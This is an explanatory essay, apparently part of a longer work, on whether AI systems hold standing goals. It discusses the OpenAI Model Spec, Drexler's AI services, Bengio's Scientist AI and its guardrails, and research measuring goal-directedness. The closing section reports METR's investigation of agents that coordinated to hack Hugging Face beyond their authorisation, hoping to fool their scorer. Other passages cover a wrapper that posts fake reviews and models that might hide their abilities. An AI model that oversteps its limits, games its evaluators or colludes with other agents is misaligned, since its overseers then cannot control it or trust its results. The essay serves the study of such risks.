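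A less reassuring sentence in the section on forbidden goals allows the assistant to consider things like self-preservation if doing so is "strictly instrumental to following the chain of command". The chain of command is OpenAI's term for the order of priority among instructions. A standing-goal genie would satisfy this condition, because it wants to stay on only so that it can keep following commands. Other rules close most of this gap, including the time limit and a ban on deception and resource acquisition without explicit authorisation. Still, the sentence separates final goals from instrumental ones, when the more important question here is whether an instrumental goal serves the present command or all future ones.

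The *Model Spec* also has permanent rules, but most of them are like the promise-keeper's. The assistant must strive to follow the applicable instructions "when producing a response", so the rule covers the answer it is writing, not how many instructions it will follow in its lifetime. It may advise a user about a quarrel with a colleague but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is its own goal and not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously, which would make them sovereigns.

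On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), this means understanding what people want and value, and using judgement when that understanding is incomplete. For example, a model comparing job offers may consider that the user once mentioned wanting predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. The preference lasts from one conversation to the next, but it is the user's, so remembering it doesn't give the model a standing goal.

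The change does move the models closer to what Bostrom called a "super-butler", a genie that serves the intention behind a command. He thought such a genie would be close to a sovereign, because a system that knows what you want has less need to wait until you ask. The update also adds explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, which works against this shift. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi judged that the chain of command was fundamentally unchanged, but regretted that users can now override the rules on side effects.

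He also contrasted OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. A model with a stable character carries its values from one task to the next. Those values could work as limits on how it does each task, or as outcomes it tries to bring about. "Minimise harm", one of OpenAI's five values, can mean either "do this job without hurting anyone" or "reduce the amount of harm in the world". The second is a very ambitious standing goal.

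These documents all describe what the developers are aiming for. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match its description, and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* links the update to the scrutiny that followed the hacking of Hugging Face, and presents that case as an example of how models can break rules while pursuing assigned goals. Harm done during a single job is the first danger of a one-command genie, and it can be explained without a standing goal.

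How developers score their models in training could matter more than the wording of any document. As with the flood planner, a score that covers only the present request gives the model no reason to influence the next one. But if developers score whole conversations by how many requests the model satisfied, the model that steers later requests gets 99 and the one that obeys gets 90. OpenAI has committed not to optimise its models' responses for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit users. But a score for user satisfaction over a long conversation, which sounds benign, would reward the same steering.

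## How to judge designs that supply ability without a goal

A genie still pursues a goal while it carries out a command. Some researchers want to leave the goals to people and build machines that supply the ability to achieve any goal but pursue none themselves. Eric Drexler would divide that ability among many limited systems. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, proposes one very knowledgeable system that only estimates probabilities.

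### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler calls his proposal comprehensive AI services. A service does something someone wants within set limits on time and resources. The village that floods might use one service to forecast the river for the next five days, another to design drainage, and another to buy sandbags with a budget of £500. The council, not any of the services, is responsible for keeping the village dry, and it decides which service to use and when.

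A general agent could also handle a problem that nobody had planned for. Drexler's scheme deals with such problems through a service that develops new services. If moles start burrowing into the flood bank, the council asks for a system that spots mole damage in photographs, and the development service builds one. The services can then cover more and more tasks, although no single service covers them all. Drexler expects AI research to speed up in this way, because much of it consists of narrow technical tasks. The result would be something like recursive improvement, but of a whole technology base, with no agent trying to make itself smarter.

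Drexler also separates learning from competence. We call a child intelligent because she can learn, and an expert intelligent because he can solve hard problems, even if he never learns anything again. So the system that learns doesn't have to be the one that acts. Drexler doubted that training one system on everything was a coherent idea, since he couldn't see what single reward would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots. That doubt now looks weak, because one language model can discuss all three. But people mostly use such models one request at a time, which fits his picture fairly well.

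Drexler accepts some agents, such as a self-driving car, which has to plan and make decisions but has a bounded task. For larger decisions, he expects planning systems to offer options to people, who won't want to give up their power. His example is a military commander who asks for several plans, each with a different balance between the effect on the enemy, the risk to civilians and international opinion, and then chooses one.

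### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, which has two parts. A **world model** generates theories to explain the available data and gives more weight to those that are short and fit well. An **inference machine** averages over these theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is right.

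Suppose the villagers ask how likely a flood is next winter if they remove an old weir. One theory, with a weight of 70%, puts the chance at 5%, and another, with a weight of 30%, puts it at 60%. The inference machine answers 21.5% (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6). A system that used only the more likely theory would answer 5%, and the villagers might remove the weir.

The design also separates what people write from what is true. If a manufacturer writes in a brochure that its flood barrier never fails, an ordinary language model learns to write similar sentences. Scientist AI would instead record that the manufacturer made the claim and estimate separately whether it is true. Bengio and his co-authors worry that a system trained to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. A system trained to explain what people write should be less likely to pick up their goals.

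### Three ingredients of dangerous agency

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three ingredients, each of which comes in degrees:

- **Intelligence** is knowledge and the ability to learn and reason with it.
- **Affordances** are the things a system is able to do in the world.
- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for one outcome over another, other things being equal.

The ability reading requires only intelligence and affordances. Intelligence is like the skill a tennis player keeps when she has no racquet, and affordances are like the racquet and the court. The pursuit reading also requires goal-directedness.

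They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would deal with most categories of loss-of-control risk. A brilliant and ambitious prisoner who can't communicate with anyone poses little threat. Neither does a weather model that sends warnings to millions of people, as long as it doesn't prefer one kind of weather to another. But the weather model could still cause deaths through wrong forecasts, or help an army choose the day for an attack. The claim doesn't cover these cases, because nobody has lost control of the model.

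Scientist AI is meant to have no goal-directedness and very few affordances, since it can only report probabilities. Restricting both is sensible because affordances are hard to remove completely. Even an isolated system can affect the world through people who read its forecasts and act on them.

Bengio and his co-authors define goal-directedness broadly. They count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and they even count a classifier that gives one category twice the weight of another. A system could therefore be goal-directed in their sense without having a standing goal. For safety, a strict standard is probably better than a loose one.

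The claim is weakest when someone applies it to one component of a larger system, because a predictor without goals and a small program with a goal together have all three ingredients.

### What researchers have published since

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. The Canadian and German governments are backing it with C$300 million, which will pay for researchers and computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA was donating computing resources to help train and evaluate core components at scale. The system was still under construction in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

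The main publication on Scientist AI is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a formal argument that the design's central component, the Predictor, can forecast what agents will do without being an agent. Any goal belongs in a **scaffold**, ordinary code around the Predictor that people can inspect. A **guardrail** in the scaffold withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. The paper doesn't include a finished method for sorting raw text into facts and claims, an important step in the design. The case for Scientist AI therefore rests on arguments about a plan, since there is no finished system to test.

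### A goal that comes from training

Suppose a developer has two river forecasters that explain past data equally well. Villagers who read the second one's forecasts tend to adjust the sluice gates until the river matches them, so its forecasts are more accurate. If the developer keeps whichever forecaster makes fewer errors, they will keep the second one and unintentionally select a system that steers people.

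Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this with **consequence-invariant training**. Developers score each candidate Predictor only by how well it explains a fixed collection of data. They never consider the effects of its answers, even when choosing between two finished versions. This rule is hard for a company to follow. Customers buy the products that work well for them, so a company that keeps its bestselling predictor is selecting it for its consequences, even if it never uses sales figures in training.

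The 2026 argument includes an example in which predictions nudge a point left or right along a line. A Predictor that steered the point to a particular spot on the right would have to treat left and right differently. Consequence-invariant training doesn't encourage this, because the two directions are mirror images. But steering towards the middle treats both directions alike, so the example doesn't rule it out. This may be a real gap, since one worry about predictors is that they would make the world more predictable, and keeping things near the middle could do that.

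A goal could also arise by accident. The 2025 proposal argues that a theory containing a hidden agenda is longer than one without it, so it starts with less weight, as a longer program does in the Legg–Hutter score. Any computation spent on scheming also leaves less for prediction. But this penalty applies directly only to the theories, and the neural network that approximates them could have habits that appear in no theory.

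The 2026 argument covers such habits too. Its main theorem is:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

A Predictor is dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail in place, raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when untrained Predictors are grouped by how badly they do on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

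The proof is short, so the main question is whether C and R are small. Bengio and his co-authors imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 risky replies to each of them. If these errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The errors might well have a common cause, however. If the Predictor mistakenly believed that flattery is harmless, it could approve all 10,000 replies, and the chance of disaster would be closer to the chance of that one mistaken belief. The paper doesn't rely on independence, and it requires training to include questions about harm, so a widespread error of this kind should lower the Predictor's score. But the paper acknowledges that R could be much larger if the training objective hardly penalises the dangerous errors.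 Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Experiments could show that R is too large, but they can't establish on their own that it is small.

Most of this argument doesn't apply to the short-term version of Scientist AI. The 2025 plan is to make an early guardrail by fine-tuning an existing language model, which has already learned by imitating people. The guardrail may be a useful safety check, but its developers couldn't claim that the training kept goals out.

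Even a Predictor without any goal may have to choose between two correct answers. Suppose villagers buy sandbags whenever they hear that the shop is likely to run out. If the Predictor forecasts a 95% chance of that, they rush to buy them and the shop probably does run out, while if it forecasts 5%, they stay at home and the shop probably doesn't. Either forecast would be accurate if published, so whoever or whatever picks the forecast also picks what happens.

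The 2025 proposal is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This removes the problem but makes the forecast less useful, because the villagers do see the answer. In the 2026 design, the scaffold makes the choice under written rules that people can check.

### A wrapper that asks for the next action

A system can also end up with a goal when someone uses a predictor's answers to choose actions. Suppose a shop has a pure predictor that takes a description of a situation and a possible outcome and returns the outcome's probability. It can't send emails, and it keeps no memory of earlier questions. A programmer writes a **wrapper**, a short program around the predictor, and gives it the goal of selling £10,000 of goods this month. The wrapper keeps a list of possible actions, queries the predictor for how likely each is to lead to the goal, and carries out the best one. It then adds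 the result to the description and repeats the process.

| Possible next action | Predicted chance at first | Predicted chance after the website deletes the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a discount | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Email past customers | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Post fake reviews from the shop's account | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Post fake reviews from new accounts | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The wrapper posts fake reviews from the shop's account. When the website deletes them, it opens new accounts and posts more. The combined system chooses actions for their effect, gets around an obstacle and tries again after a failure, so it shows all three marks of pursuit. The predictor hasn't changed, and every number it gave may be honest and accurate.

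The wrapper could work without its own list by asking the model what a ruthless shopkeeper would probably do next and then doing that. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent this way, on purpose or by accident.

The best argument for these designs is that the goal is easy to find, because it is a line in the wrapper that anyone can read, change or delete. That is much better than a goal hidden in a neural network. In the design that *AI Safety* (2026) describes, the scaffold proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the consequences. The paper adds that the whole system needs separate safety checks. The advantage shrinks if the wrapper is itself a trained model. The 2026 safety argument leaves open whether agents built on top of the Predictor are safe.

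The predictor can also check the wrapper's choices. If the shop's system checked how likely each action was to break the law, it could reject the fake reviews and email past customers instead. This works only if the programmer can't remove the check and the total risk is limited. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that would raise the odds of some disaster by 10% or more, and the odds start at one in a million. A hundred answers that each raised the odds by just under 10% would bring the chance to about 1.4%. One solution proposed in the 2026 argument is to divide a fixed risk budget among the answers.

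Another objection, from *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), is that a guardrail has to be as capable as the agent it checks, so it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all. This is a fair question about guarding somebody else's agent, and it is also a reason to build the agent from the Predictor and a readable scaffold.

### Services that keep each other going

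Drexler's services could together acquire a standing goal. Suppose the river forecaster orders sandbags whenever it forecasts a level above three metres, and each delivery triggers another forecast. Each run ends within minutes and costs at most £500, but a weekly loop could spend £26,000 a year without anyone asking it to, and it would continue after the villagers had moved away.

Like a thermostat, this loop persists, but it doesn't look for an alternative if the sandbag supplier closes. If someone also connected it to the service that develops new services, it might build one that finds suppliers, and it would then both persist and adjust.

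Drexler argues that services would need long-term goals before they tried to merge. That is a good answer if nobody is connecting them, but it doesn't cover a busy council clerk who links two services to save time.

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents in 2026 in which AI agents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. This is some evidence that groups of AI systems can pursue things nobody asked for, but it is much weaker evidence about services that answer and stop, because the systems involved were already agents with tasks of their own. The formal argument for Scientist AI covers only a single Predictor, with combinations of several left to future work.

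### Goals that users bring

A system without goals can still serve users who have harmful ones. Bengio and his co-authors accept that Scientist AI could help people design weapons or propaganda, and think that preventing this will take laws and treaties as well as guardrails. Drexler says he worries less about whether organisations will make aligned AI than about whether the organisations themselves are aligned with general goals.

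Users can also supply a goal that never ends. Drexler's own example of a nasty scenario is a reinforcement learner with full internet access, told to make as much money as possible. Many people will want something like it, for the reasons in Gwern's argument from demand.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls Scientist AI an architectural bet, which depends on turning growth in capability into better explanations instead of open-ended agency. The bet looks reasonable for the Predictor itself. It is much less certain once people use the Predictor, because someone could write a wrapper that turns it into an agent in an afternoon.

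### What a designer must show

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a system that makes predictions "without pursuing goals of its own". Like Karnofsky's tool, such a system would only have the ability to achieve goals, but "of its own" leaves room for goals that come from someone else's code. Before claiming that a system has abilities and no goal, a designer should do each item below. Failing one doesn't prove that the system has a goal, but it limits what the designer can claim.

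1. Name everything the claim covers. "The predictor has no goal" may be true when "the product has no goal" is false.
2. Show that developers never used the effects of the system's outputs to train it or to choose between versions. User ratings and sales figures count as effects.
3. Show that the system carries nothing from one request to the next, by asking the same question before and after a long series of other requests.
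4. Publish the rule that decides between answers when more than one would come true.
5. List every program that can turn an output into an action, with its goal, its spending limit and the date on which it stops.
6. Set limits on cost and risk for all the connected parts together, then leave them running for a month without any requests, and explain anything they do.
7. Show who can remove the harm checks, and whether a user can put the system in a loop without them.
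8. Test how each trained part behaves when circumstances change, since a design document describes only what its developers intended.

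## How to test whether a system uses its abilities for a goal

The simplest way to test a trained system is to give it a task and see whether it succeeds. Success is good evidence of ability, unless the system got lucky. It is much weaker evidence that the system was pursuing the goal, because a system can succeed without really trying. Failure doesn't rule out pursuit either, because a system can do its best and still fail.

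Suppose two pupils each score 60% on a maths test. One did her best, while the other could have answered everything but got bored and handed it in early. Their teacher can't tell them apart from the scores, but she could if she knew how well each pupil does on each kind of question. A pass is also ambiguous if the test is so easy that a pupil who ticked boxes at random would probably pass.

Psychologists who study motivation often measure how long someone keeps going. In some tests people have to do more and more work for the same reward, and in others they look for words in jumbled letters that may not contain any. Persistence is a less reliable measure for language models, which sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, so a long run of attempts may reflect repetition rather than determination.

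### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did what the teacher would need to do. They wanted to know how far a model tends to put its abilities to work on a goal that someone gives it, and they measure this in four steps:

1. Break a task into subtasks and test the model on each one separately.
2. Use the results to predict how well the model would do on the whole task if it used its abilities fully.
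3. Give the model the whole task and record how well it does.
4. Work out how well a system that acted at random would do.

The score is the share of the distance from chance to the prediction that the model covers:

goal-directedness = (achieved − chance) / (predicted − chance)

If chance gives 2 points, the prediction is 10 and the model achieves 8, the score is 6/8, or three quarters. Here are some other invented cases:

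| Model | Chance | Predicted | Achieved | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able but half-hearted | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Weak but doing its best | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Able but acting at random | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Abler than the testers thought | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.5 |

The weak model gets fewer points than the half-hearted one but a higher score, because it does everything it is able to do.

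The tasks take place in a text version of a child's building blocks. The model types commands to measure, pick up or stack three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The measurements are noisy. One reading of a 9 cm block is typically wrong by about 0.9 cm, while the average of nine readings is wrong by only about 0.3 cm, so a careful model measures each block several times. There are four main tasks:

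- **Information gathering.** Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks.
- **Cognitive effort.** Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible, and state the answer.
- **Plan and execute.** Do the same, but also build the towers. The environment swaps about a fifth of the model's actions for random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
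- **Combined.** Do all of this without being told the heights.

For the tallest-tower task, the only subtask is estimating the height of one block. The researchers first record the errors a model makes when it estimates heights and does nothing else. They then simulate building towers with those errors. Each simulation takes a set of blocks, adds one of the recorded errors to each block's height, picks the two blocks that now seem tallest, and records the true height of the tower they make. The predicted score is the average over 10,000 simulations, and the chance score comes from picking two blocks at random.

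Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Most did not use their abilities fully, even with at most five blocks to arrange. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on two of the tasks their shortfall was small enough that it might have been due to chance.

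The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when estimating heights was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them and built a poor tower.

The results also show that goal-directedness differs from performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they built the towers about as well as separate tests of their abilities predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when they only had to build, but they did no better than the others on the whole task, which lowered their scores.

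The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. A separate test measured whether a model building a tower of 15 blocks started again after the tower was made to collapse at a set height. The order was similar, except for the Gemini models. This consistency suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model, at least in tasks with blocks.

### Unwilling or unable

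A shortfall could also occur because the model can't combine its abilities, rather than because it isn't trying. A model that measures well and stacks well may be unable to do both together, just as someone who can juggle and ride a unicycle may be unable to do both at once.

Everitt and colleagues found in their logs that the models nearly always had the right idea about how to combine the steps, though some needed a nudge to look beyond their first arrangement. The greater length of the combined tasks didn't explain the drop in performance either. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the tallest-tower task when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement doesn't teach a model to measure blocks, so at least part of the shortfall was probably unwillingness. But the encouraged model still did far worse than predicted, and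 the rest of the gap could come from either unwillingness or inability.

The method also assumes that models try harder on the small subtasks than on the whole task. A model that held back equally on both would score near 1, because testers would underestimate its ability and its performance on the whole task would match their estimate. This could matter for a model with a reason to hide its abilities. A refusal or low-effort attempt on a subtask lowers the prediction, so testers would want to separate attempts from successes on subtasks too, as Harding and Sharadin recommend for capability tests.

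The eight models are now old. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but found them hard to test because they often made up the environment's replies. Newer agents that work for days on software might score very differently.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

A year earlier, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different test, which doesn't require a separate measure of ability. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in saying a system has a goal if this helps us predict what it will do. The paper's measure, **maximum entropy goal-directedness**, quantifies how much attributing a goal to the system helps.

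In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To measure how directed it is towards cheese, you compare two predictions. The first assumes that the mouse moves at random. The second assumes that it is after the cheese with some degree of success, and is otherwise as random as possible, so that the prediction adds no further assumptions about mice. You then choose the degree of success that fits the mouse best. The score is:

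score = average of [log q − log (1/n)]

Here q is the probability the second prediction assigned to the move the mouse made, n is the number of available moves, and the logarithms are natural.

For this mouse, the best-fitting prediction is an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The average of log q is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, which is −0.50. With two moves available, log (1/n) is −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves. One that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes left also scores 0, because it reaches the cheese only half the time.

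A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is very unlikely to be an accident, but they note that anyone who dislikes it can make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance. This choice is much like the one between the plain Legg–Hutter score and its absolute value.

The experiments used a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal square while wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. When the agent chose more of its moves at random, its score for pursuing the goal fell towards 0, as expected. A second experiment kept the agent's behaviour optimal but made the goal easier by enlarging the target from one square to two, three and four. The score also fell, although the agent was succeeding as well as any agent could. If many ways of acting lead to success, success is weak evidence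 that the agent was aiming for it.

The measure doesn't separate a weak agent from a half-hearted one. A mouse with a blocked nose that tries hard and finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and so does a mouse with a perfect nose that finds it equally often because it doesn't always try. Everitt and colleagues criticise earlier measures, including this one, for ignoring differences in capability. (Tom Everitt is an author of both papers.) Their method would score the first mouse 1 and the second lower.

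Researchers can use the 2024 measure even when they don't know the system's goal. They choose a set of possible goals, calculate the score for each, and report the highest. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends videos or articles. Someone may suspect that the system is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in what direction.

The score depends heavily on which goals are in the set. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation, like Shah's twitching robot, gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure how directed a language model is towards the text it writes. If the set leaves out the goal the system is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. For this reason, they describe the score as a measure of evidence, and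 warn that a lack of evidence for a goal isn't evidence that the system has none.

The score also doesn't always distinguish a final goal from an instrumental one. If the mouse can get the cheese only by standing on a certain square, one of the paper's theorems implies that it scores at least as high for reaching that square as for getting the cheese. To find out which goal the mouse is pursuing, you would have to move the cheese and see where the mouse goes.

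### Mice, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such test can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with some awkward variations on the mouse:

- There is no cheese in the grid. Every way of moving is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that is looking for it can't be told from one that is wandering about.
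- A stone takes the mouse's place. It can't move at all, so the best it could do is the same as doing nothing.
- A black hole takes the cheese's place. The mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so a mouse that wants to collect black holes behaves like any other.

MacDermott and colleagues had proved that an agent always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect, which seems to deal with all three cases. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in these cases, so every way of behaving gets the highest score. That is true, but it doesn't seem very damaging if the score measures evidence, because watching a stone provides no evidence about whether it craves cheese.

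They think the method of Everitt and colleagues might avoid these cases, since it takes ability into account. In that formula, the stone's predicted score equals its chance score, so the fraction is 0/0, which is undefined. This is arguably the right result, because a test of pursuit works only where trying would make a difference.

Their objection about detail is harder to meet. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or something yellow. It might want to eat it now, or to stop another mouse from having it. The mouse would run down the same corridor in every case. A tester can rule out some of these goals by swapping the cheese for bread or painting it blue, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test, since someone who only wants to protect the cheese in a cupboard doesn't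 need to know which kind the mouse prefers.

Other agents make the test harder still. If two mice are after the same cheese and one walks away, that mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To tell which, you have to work out what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a system fits the model researchers chose for it, not a property of the system itself. They would rather watch agents in realistic simulations, but they accept that the existing measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. This seems a fair description of what the scores mean, but a score that depends on a chosen set of goals can still give correct predictions. For example, someone setting a trap mostly needs to know where the mouse will go, and assuming that it is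 after the cheese can predict this even when the cheese is moved.

### Looking inside the model

Knowing what an agent believes would help us judge whether it is pursuing a goal. Someone who walks to the wrong railway station because her timetable is out of date is still trying to catch a train, but an observer who knew only where the trains leave from might think she wasn't. Researchers can try to find out what a language model believes by reading its internal activity.

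Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of this approach too. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They think this is because networks can carry out the same task in very different ways internally. That is a good reason to doubt that one detector could recognise a goal in every system, but it is weaker evidence against reading the activity of a single network as it works.

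*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that anyone can run, in this way. The model receives a text map of a grid with walls and has to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids range from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

The first tests looked at how the model moved through a grid towards a goal. It chose the best move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as heading for the bottom right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run.

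The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in about two thirds of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Nobody had asked for the key, so this is a small example of behavior driven by something other than the instructions.

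To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a **probe**, a small network that takes the model's internal activity as input and predicts what is in each square. The probe was about 70% accurate. It usually placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions, but its map of the walls was imprecise. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with the model's moves.

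On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among the best ones on the decoded map. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The 58% match is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. In an open grid, if the goal is above and to the right, both "up" and "right" are correct, so a move often has about an even chance of being correct on a map that puts the goal in the wrong place. The model's moves also matched the real grid better than the decoded one, at about 87%. The researchers think the decoded grid did worse because they forced a blurred map to give one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several possible positions, its match rose above the real grid's,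 but allowing more positions would raise the match for almost any agent, because more moves then count as correct.

They also looked for plans. Just before the model gave its first move, a probe of its activity could predict that move 66% of the time, compared with 42% before the model had reasoned about the problem and 25% for guessing. The probe predicted the first five moves together better from the activity before the reasoning, though it got all five right in only 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model seems to start with a rough plan and then focus on the next step.

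The remaining question is whether the model uses the information that the probes find, since a probe might detect information that has no effect on behaviour. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer and at particular points in the text. Replacing a single layer at the points where the probes worked had no effect. The researchers therefore leave open whether the decoded maps and plans cause the behaviour.

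### Goals that come from the tester

In the blocks and grid tasks, the prompt gives the model a goal, and the run ends when the model finishes or runs out of steps. A high score shows that the model will use its abilities for a goal it has been given, but a system with no goal between tasks could still score 1.

Everitt and colleagues say they test only the goal in the prompt, not any goals the model may have acquired in training. They add that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block nine times. A low score could therefore mean either that a model isn't strongly directed toward any goal or that it is strongly directed toward being brief.

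To find out whether a system has a standing goal, researchers have to vary or remove the task. The 2024 measure could help because it can score goals that nobody supplied, but only if the researchers think of the right goal and collect behaviour from situations where the task is absent. In their cliff experiments, MacDermott and colleagues scored policies they had built to suit a given reward, so those results are not evidence about what a trained model would pursue if left to itself.

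### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, when they hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

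In each exercise, an agent must break into a test program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. The instructions said that other approaches would fail. The exercises' creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them later joined the attack.

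Unlike the model that measured each block once, the agents showed all three marks of pursuit. They chose actions for their expected effects, looked for other routes when one was blocked, and kept going for days. It is harder to say which of several possible goals they were pursuing.

The explanation that the agents were doing the exercise as instructed doesn't fit, because they often wrote that their actions were outside the task. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. A few held back. One decided the attack was malicious and stayed out, and another kept going but avoided deleting or restarting anything. METR found that such doubts very rarely limited what the agents did.

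**Getting a pass** fits much better. The investigators had AI analysts label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
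| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Another agent assigned the work | 25 |
| Reset the test program | 25 |
| Help the other agents | 21 |

The agents already knew how to work out the hidden text. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the text in the wrong way, so they wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. According to METR, this belief was false. OpenAI's version had no such check, and an agent could have passed by handing in the text. The attack makes sense as an attempt to pass given what the agents believed, though it would seem pointless to someone who considered only what would have worked.

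The goal of helping the other agents explains some behavior that the goal of passing doesn't. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing in order to get information for the group. Others arranged for information to reach the group after their own runs had ended, when it could no longer help them pass. METR also saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

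This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of the agents that made sacrifices thought they had already spoiled their own chances. One reasoned that "our own utility maybe already near zero". Giving up something they thought was nearly worthless shows little generosity. There is also a more ordinary explanation. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to work with other agents in certain cases, and they may have taken messages from one another as instructions. Rajcic and Søgaard's two mice are relevant here because it is hard to assign a goal to one agent when its choices depend so much on what hundreds of others ask it to do.

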